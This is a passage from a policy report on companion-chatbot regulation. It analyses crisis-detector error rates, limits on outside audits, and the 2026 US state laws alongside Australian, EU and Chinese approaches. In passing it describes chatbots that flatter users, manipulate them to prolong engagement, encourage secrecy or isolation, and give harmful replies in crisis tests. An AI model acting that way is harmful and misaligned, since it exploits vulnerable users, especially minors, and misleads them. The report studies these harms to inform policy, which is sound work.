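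A second check would reduce false alarms. Suppose trained reviewers read all 11,410 flagged conversations, correctly confirm 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. They would confirm about 1,283 people at risk and 499 who were not, so roughly seven in ten confirmations would be correct. But the whole process would now miss about 218 of the 1,500 people at risk, and strangers would have read the private conversations of nearly 10,000 people who were not. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, but an ambiguous joke could easily lead to the same mistake in both checks.

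It makes sense to match the response to how certain the danger is. An alert can trigger a question, the answer can trigger an offer of human help, and only clear signs of immediate danger would justify contacting someone without the user's consent. If a provider also lowered the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, about 59% of the initial alerts would be correct. That would improve accuracy more than catching the remaining 75 people.

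Audits measure how often a chatbot offers a crisis line, but they don't show whether the referral works. No outcome study has followed chatbot users to see how many call, or whether those who get the message are safer a week later.

### What outsiders cannot check

Providers disclose some of their results, such as the OpenAI figures on distress described earlier. Those figures omit the two error rates needed for the calculation above, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how many of its alerts are correct.

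Outsiders can test what a chatbot says without the company's help, as Liao and colleagues did. They can also publish the conversations for others to examine. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a labelled set of 1,674 dialogues between simulated people and Replika. But outside testers can't see how often real users encounter the same behaviour or what those users do next. They also can't check how many minors an age estimator misses, because they don't know users' real ages.

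Outsiders also can't easily trace the cause of a failure. Liao and colleagues could not tell whether the failures came from a model's training, its hidden instructions or the design of the product. Companion apps change without public version numbers, so if a harmful reply disappears next month, an outsider can't tell whether the company fixed it, the company replaced the model, or the new test happened not to trigger it. A dated public record of changes would remove some of that doubt without revealing users' conversations.

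## Laws on companion chatbots and how they deal with uncertainty

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, most of them within the previous year. The two most ambitious, which California and New York adopted that autumn, handle uncertainty differently. California will make companies test their chatbots for harm to children and submit to audits. New York has banned twelve kinds of chatbot feature for minors, and its attorney general can add to the list but not shorten it.

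### From two states to twelve

New York's first companion chatbot law took effect in November 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws by 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states that year.

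Lawmakers knew the evidence was thin. In its analysis of one bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee called the full effects of replacing human connection with AI "unknown", especially for children, but still supported a framework of protections.

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have restricted minors' access to companion chatbots, in 2025. According to the Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025), he objected to preparing young people for a world full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether". The bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that they paused it after other child-safety groups criticised the measure and the decision to bypass the legislature. Legislators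 built on the measure's framework in their own bills, one of which became SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and New York's S9051B followed on 28 October.

### Duties that most states share

All twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but the required frequency varies by state. According to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026), Connecticut, Washington and Georgia require a notice at least hourly for minors and every three hours for adults, while California and Oregon require one only every three hours. New York's first law requires a notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and then every three hours (Counsel Stack, *New York Statutes*, 2026). No trial supports any of these intervals. SB 1119 handles this better than the others because it replaces California's three-hour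 rule for minors with a notice "reinforced periodically", so companies can adjust the interval as evidence arrives.

All twelve also require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. If a user stays at risk after the first referral, Oregon and Connecticut require a further response based on clinical best practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that Connecticut's law leaves "clinical best practices" undefined. This makes compliance less certain but lets the standard improve as clinicians learn more.

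From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), the text of the law, limits these reports to the count and a description of the company's protocols. A rise in referrals could mean more distress, more users or a more sensitive detector. The count will be hard to interpret because the reports will leave out the number of users and the rate of false alarms.

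Ten of the twelve states have extra rules for minors; Rhode Island's law and New York's first law do not. Most of these rules apply only if a provider knows or should know that a user is a minor. They typically require parental controls and reasonable measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation. Colorado and Georgia also require providers to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk that minors will access sexually explicit features.

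Several states also forbid chatbots to pose as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends the ban to dietitians and lawyers. These bans need the least new evidence because states have long licensed such professions, and the danger of taking advice from an impostor doesn't depend on how attachment to chatbots works.

### Connecticut's change of test

Connecticut nearly adopted a much stricter rule for minors. PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* describes a version that would have barred companies from offering a companion to a minor if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion was capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's April summary, *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), also describes a capability test, and Tobey and colleagues still attributed that test to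 Connecticut in September.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Senate Bill No. 5* (2026), enacted in May, instead allows a company to offer a companion chatbot to minors if it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed harms.

A language model can produce almost any text if a user pushes it hard enough, so a strict capability test comes close to a ban. Even the best assistants in the audit by Liao and colleagues sometimes behaved harmfully, so every product they tested might have failed such a test. Under a test based on measures, some failures are expected, and compliance depends on what the company did to prevent them.

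Most states with rules for minors require "reasonable" measures, so a court can find a whole industry careless. Connecticut's wording makes it easier for a company to defend itself by arguing that it did what its competitors do. If every competitor flatters teenagers, Connecticut's standard protects few teenagers. But the standard can also become stricter without new legislation if one company's better safeguard becomes normal practice.

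### New York's twelve banned features

S9051B applies to any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This covers ChatGPT as clearly as Replika. It exempts customer service bots, companies' internal systems, and tools for research, efficiency or technical help that cannot discuss anything else. The text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), bans design features that do any of the following with a minor:

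| | Banned feature |
|---|---|
| a | Suggests that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions |
| b | States or implies a personal relationship, a professional relationship or a position of authority |
| c | Offers personal opinions or emotional appeals, even when the user asks |
| d | Engages in flattery or sycophancy |
| e | Raises the user's emotions, unprompted, beyond a direct response |
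| f | Uses health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
| g | Deceives minors about being a machine without feelings |
| h | Simulates companionship or deceives minors in other ways that the attorney general specifies |
| i | Promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse |
| j | Encourages secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help |
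| k | Puts engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails |
| l | Produces or facilitates sexually explicit material |

Few people would defend the last four. The first six cover many of the relationship-seeking behaviours that raised attachment in the trial of warmth, but they also cover some useful ones. For example, a history tutor that plays Abraham Lincoln suggests that it is a human character. A chatbot that helps with an essay and then asks a panicking student how she is feeling may have gone beyond a direct response.

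The memory rule in S9051B could make a chatbot less safe. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he is thinking about suicide, then starts a new session on Tuesday with a question about painkillers, the chatbot may treat it as an ordinary question about headaches because it no longer has Monday's information. The rule has no exception for safety. California's new law also switches memory off by default for most minors, but its definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe.

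The ban applies to every user in New York until the provider has checked that the user is an adult. A user's own word is enough to show that he is a minor but not that he is an adult. Providers must offer more than one method of checking age, including one that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the provider, and must delete the data collected immediately afterwards. Adults who decline the check will get the restricted chatbot.

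In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), Kyle Sepe of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that the bill's vague definitions would discourage useful AI for young people and that it should cover only children under 13. He was writing about an earlier version, but the complaint about vagueness still applies. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026)). A defender of the law could answer that companies can easily evade a precise list of banned behaviors, for example with the "one more thing" farewell described earlier.

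The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about nine weeks after the governor signed it. Many teenagers' companions will presumably lose their persona and much of their memory within that time, and the law doesn't require providers to give users notice or help. Evidence from earlier disruptions suggests that these changes will hurt some of the teenagers.

### California's defaults, tests and audits

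From July 2027, SB 1119 requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. The company must describe its tests, explain why if it relied only on public benchmarks, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition of a companion chatbot to cover some general-purpose assistants, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on how a company markets it.

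The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. They turn off push notifications and most memory of earlier conversations, and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Users aged 16 and over may have memory if the company has effective safeguards for it. No published trial shows that two hours is a better limit than one or three. Parents can change a limit they think is wrong, which makes this rule easier to correct than most, but a child without a linked parent account cannot have the limit changed.

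Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing 14 things with a child, including claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks and encouraging reliance on it for emotional support. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either give the child a direct connection to a crisis line or alert a linked parent, unless alerting the parent could put the child in serious danger. After finding such a threat, it must also keep records of conversations that indicate a risk of serious self-harm for at least three years, so a policy of rapid deletion would not destroy the evidence.

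Independent audits begin by 2029 and repeat every two years. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, shows that companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which limits what the public will learn from the audits. In the crisis tests by Liao and colleagues, Character.AI and Replika did far worse than the leading assistants, and a platform that sold at auction for about $32 million is very unlikely to earn $500 million a year. The exemption spares small companies an expense, but it probably leaves out some of the products that most need an audit.

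The second limit is secrecy. The company publishes only a high-level summary, and the full report stays confidential even if the attorney general obtains it. Earlier drafts would have sent every report to the attorney general and required a yearly public account of the audits (CalMatters, 2026), but the final law does neither. Researchers will have little information for studying which safeguards work.

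On 1 January 2027, SB 1119 repeals SB 243's specific protections for known minors, including the reminder to take a break, but most of its own protections don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California's companion laws appear to give minors fewer specific protections than they have now.

### Who can enforce the laws

| Law | Who can bring a case | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first law | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
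| California, SB 243 | Anyone the violation injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Attorney general | Penalties under the state's unfair trade practices law |
| California, SB 1119 | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
| | A harmed child or a parent | Actual damages |
| New York, S9051B | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and profits |

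Of the two 2025 laws, only California's lets victims sue, although *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* says both do. The enforcement clause of New York's law (New York State Senate, *Enforcement*, 2025) mentions only the attorney general.

At $5,000 per child, the maximum penalty for one negligent failure that affected 100,000 children in California would be $500 million. New York's maximum is harder to calculate because S9051B doesn't specify whether violations are counted by message, feature or child.

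Private lawsuits can bring out evidence that a regulator never asked for, since each side can demand the other's documents. But they are slow, and a settlement may keep the documents private. SB 1119 allows private lawsuits only for actual harm, and a claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress, so a teenager who gradually stops seeing friends would probably have no case. New York's attorney general could act on the same conduct without proof that it had harmed anyone.

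### When encouragement becomes flattery

The 2026 laws in New York, California and Connecticut all restrict praise, but each defines the offence differently. New York bans "flattery or sycophancy" without qualification. California restricts praise that is "disproportionate to the context". Connecticut restricts excessive praise only when it is used as a manipulative technique to prolong the interaction.

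Suppose a 15-year-old shows a chatbot a poem. She says it is her first in a year because classmates laughed at the last one. The poem is ordinary apart from one good line. The table gives a plausible reading of how each law would treat a chatbot that regularly gave replies like these.

| Reply | New York | California | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The line about the bus stop works because it never mentions loneliness." | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
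| "It took courage to write again after that." | Probably lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| "This is brilliant. You're a born poet." | Unlawful | Probably unlawful | Depends on the intent |
| "You're a born poet, and only I can see it. Bring me another tomorrow." | Unlawful | Unlawful | Probably unlawful |

The first reply is the best of the four because it tells her something true that she can use. But slightly rewording it to "I love the line about the bus stop" could make it a problem in New York, because S9051B separately bans presenting personal opinions.

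The laws differ most in how they treat flattery, such as a chatbot telling a user "You're a born poet." Connecticut's attorney general would have to show that someone intended such praise to keep the user talking. Often nobody did, since a company that trains a model on users' ratings may make it flattering by accident. A test of intent will tend to miss this design harm. California's wording avoids this problem, but someone has to decide how much praise an ordinary poem deserves. New York's ban on flattery needs a definition too, because the word usually means insincere or excessive praise.

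Regulators could make the question more objective by testing whether a chatbot's praise depends on the quality of the work. A tester would submit the same poems twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the poems averaged 8 out of 10 as the user's own and 5 as a stranger's (invented figures), the three-point difference would be due to the claimed authorship. Some difference is just politeness, so a regulator would have to decide how much to allow, and could change that limit later.

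Companies might not wait for such a test. In New York, a company risks a $25,000 penalty if its chatbot praises the girl too much, but no penalty if the reply is so guarded that she gives up writing. The safest choice legally is therefore a chatbot that hardly encourages anyone.

### Access, relationships and accountability

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* sorts rules for companion chatbots into three kinds. "Locks and blocks" control who can use a chatbot and what it may produce, for example through age checks and bans on content about suicide. Relational rules cover the bond between user and chatbot, including a chatbot's claims to have feelings. Accountability rules require providers to assess risks, accept complaints and report to a regulator.

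The paper argues that good regulation needs all three kinds of rule, since a chatbot can isolate someone over many months without sending a message that a content filter would catch. It found that the American laws of 2025 were weak on accountability, and that OpenAI's own rules were the most advanced on relationships but nobody could enforce them. SB 1119 now combines all three kinds, whereas S9051B has many relational bans but few duties to assess or report.

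#### Australia's industry code

Australia focused first on harmful content and gave little attention to companionship. The industry drafts a code, which the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, approves and enforces with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. A provider must assess the risk that its system will produce restricted material, such as pornography or content about self-harm. If the risk is high, it must check users' ages; if medium, it can choose between age checks and safeguards against the material. It must also employ trust and safety staff and report every year.

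The code also applies to websites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. They must require their customers to follow it and provide a way to complain. The code therefore covers some downloadable models, which the American laws hardly cover, although a website can't retrieve a copy that someone has already downloaded.

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* considers the code the most balanced of the approaches it compared and a promising template for other countries. The paper discloses that one of its authors has an honorary advisory role with the commissioner, and it acknowledges that close cooperation with industry can leave a regulator too sympathetic to industry. The code contains few relational rules, but the regulator can issue new guidance on risk assessment without new legislation, so it could add dependence to the risks companies must consider.

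#### A general duty of care

The paper's main proposal is a general duty of care, which would require providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. The argument is that people who profit from others' reliance on them are already held to a higher legal standard, and companion providers profit from reliance on a huge scale. Specific rules would remain, but following them would not be enough to prove that a company had met its duty.

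Companies would reasonably object that they couldn't know in advance what the duty required. The paper responds by offering established legal ideas such as reasonableness as limits. It also warns that pressure for certainty led Britain to turn a planned duty of care for online platforms into fairly specific rules. Something similar happened in California, where drafts of SB 1119 included a duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of the listed harms to minors, until the legislature removed it.

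A duty of care adapts well to new evidence, because a harm becomes foreseeable once good research has revealed it. But it also gives companies a reason not to study dependence among their own users, since such research makes the harm foreseeable and increases their liability. Compulsory risk assessments would stop companies from avoiding this research, which is a good reason to adopt them together with a duty of care.

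Acting in users' best interests is a harder standard to apply. A court might have to decide whether an evening with a chatbot was good for a contented widower, who may not want the court to judge that for him.

### Europe, China and Washington

The European Union's AI Act has treated companion chatbots as low-risk systems, with a basic duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act also bans manipulative techniques, and the exploitation of weaknesses due to age or disability, if they distort people's behaviour and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm condition limits the ban's use against companion chatbots, because researchers disagree about whether they cause significant harm. Another gap, identified in the Bennett School's article, is that the Act's rules on recognising emotions cover only biometric data, such as a face or voice, so they do not apply to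 a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words.

China's internet regulator proposed rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft called for services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and for a human to take over the conversation if a user explicitly threatened suicide. A human can respond to things that a script would miss, but false alarms would also put strangers into many private conversations.

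The US Federal Trade Commission began with an inquiry in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children and teenagers. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. This kind of inquiry directly addresses the shortage of evidence, as long as the commission publishes what it learns.

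Congress has done little so far. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) describes the CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026. The bill would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and switch off rewards and notifications. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

### Objections to age checks, bans and conflicting state rules

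In a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose accepts that chatbots need effective rules to protect children but argues that legislators are copying measures that failed with social media. Age checks for everyone collect more personal data and inconvenience adults, and bans cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose proposes that parents mark a device as belonging to a child, and that apps with age-restricted content have to check for that mark.

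California's system is closer to Ambrose's plan than the criticism suggests. Operating systems will collect a user's age at account setup and share only the user's age bracket, one of four, with apps. The main difference is the default, since under Ambrose's plan a child whose parents never switched on the mark would get the adult version. Parents who overlook a setting may also overlook what their child says to a chatbot, so California's default protects the children who probably need it more.

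*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* answers the objection to bans by pointing out that most of the new rules still let minors use chatbots with safeguards, so minors lose less than they would under a full ban. It also recommends that governments and companies introduce restrictions gradually and with notice.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because companies can respond to strict rules by excluding minors. Under SB 1119, a company that does so is exempt from nearly every requirement except the age check and a duty to explain how it works. Newsom had rejected an earlier bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots, but the one he signed gives companies a financial reason to exclude them.

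Ambrose also opposes time limits and what the report calls scapegoating sycophancy. The objection to time limits is reasonable, because no trial has tested one on users of companion chatbots. There is at least some evidence against sycophancy, however. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of an agreeable chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their human contacts.

The last complaint is that dozens of different state laws would make compliance expensive without protecting children better. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that companies may give all users the hourly notice Connecticut requires. That would make compliance simpler, but it would also let the strictest state set the rule for the rest, even if that rule is a poor one. A federal law would remove the conflicts between state laws, but any mistake in it would apply everywhere, leaving no state for comparison.

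Supporters of the new laws reply that waiting is also an experiment on children. Common Sense Media, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, accused technology companies of using children as "guinea pigs". That criticism is fair, but it also applies to legislators if they change the chatbots millions of children use without measuring the effects.

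### How easily each rule can change

| Technique | Who can change it | New evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|
| New York's bans | The legislature; the attorney general can only add | Complaints and court cases |
| California's time and memory defaults | The legislature; parents, for their own child | Little, unless researchers can compare settings |
| Reasonable measures | Courts, as knowledge improves | Court cases |
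| Connecticut's industry standards | The industry, by changing its practice | None required |
| Risk assessments and audits | Companies and auditors, by improving their tests | A good deal, mostly confidential |
| Australia's code | Industry and the regulator together | Annual reports and complaints |
| General duty of care | Courts, case by case | Court cases |

New York's list is the hardest to correct. The attorney general can clarify its terms and decide which cases to bring, but can't remove the memory rule if it turns out to endanger children. This hardly matters for the ban on promoting suicide, which no study is likely to overturn, but it matters a great deal for the bans on opinions, memory and questions about feelings. Those bans are guesses about what makes a chatbot harmful, and the attorney general can't withdraw any of them. In the earlier worked example, a rule that the regulator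 could easily withdraw was worth adopting at a 7% chance of harm, but a permanent one was worth adopting only above 17%.

The legislature could fix this by letting the attorney general suspend a relational ban when evidence shows that the ban does more harm than good. It could also give those bans an expiry date. Neither S9051B nor the chatbot provisions of the California and Connecticut laws expire.

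California's approach is easier to correct because much of it depends on what is reasonable and companies must keep testing. Its weakness is that most test results will stay in company files. Publishing the test methods and error rates, without trade secrets or users' conversations, would let regulators in other states learn from them.

The laws' different starting dates also create a natural experiment. From January to June 2027, New York's restrictions will be in force but most of California's won't. Researchers could survey teenagers in both states before January and again in June to see whether loneliness, distress and time with friends change differently. The comparison will fail if companies apply New York's rules nationwide, and surveys would still miss rare disasters. The first survey has to take place within the next four weeks, because nobody can collect the starting figures afterwards.
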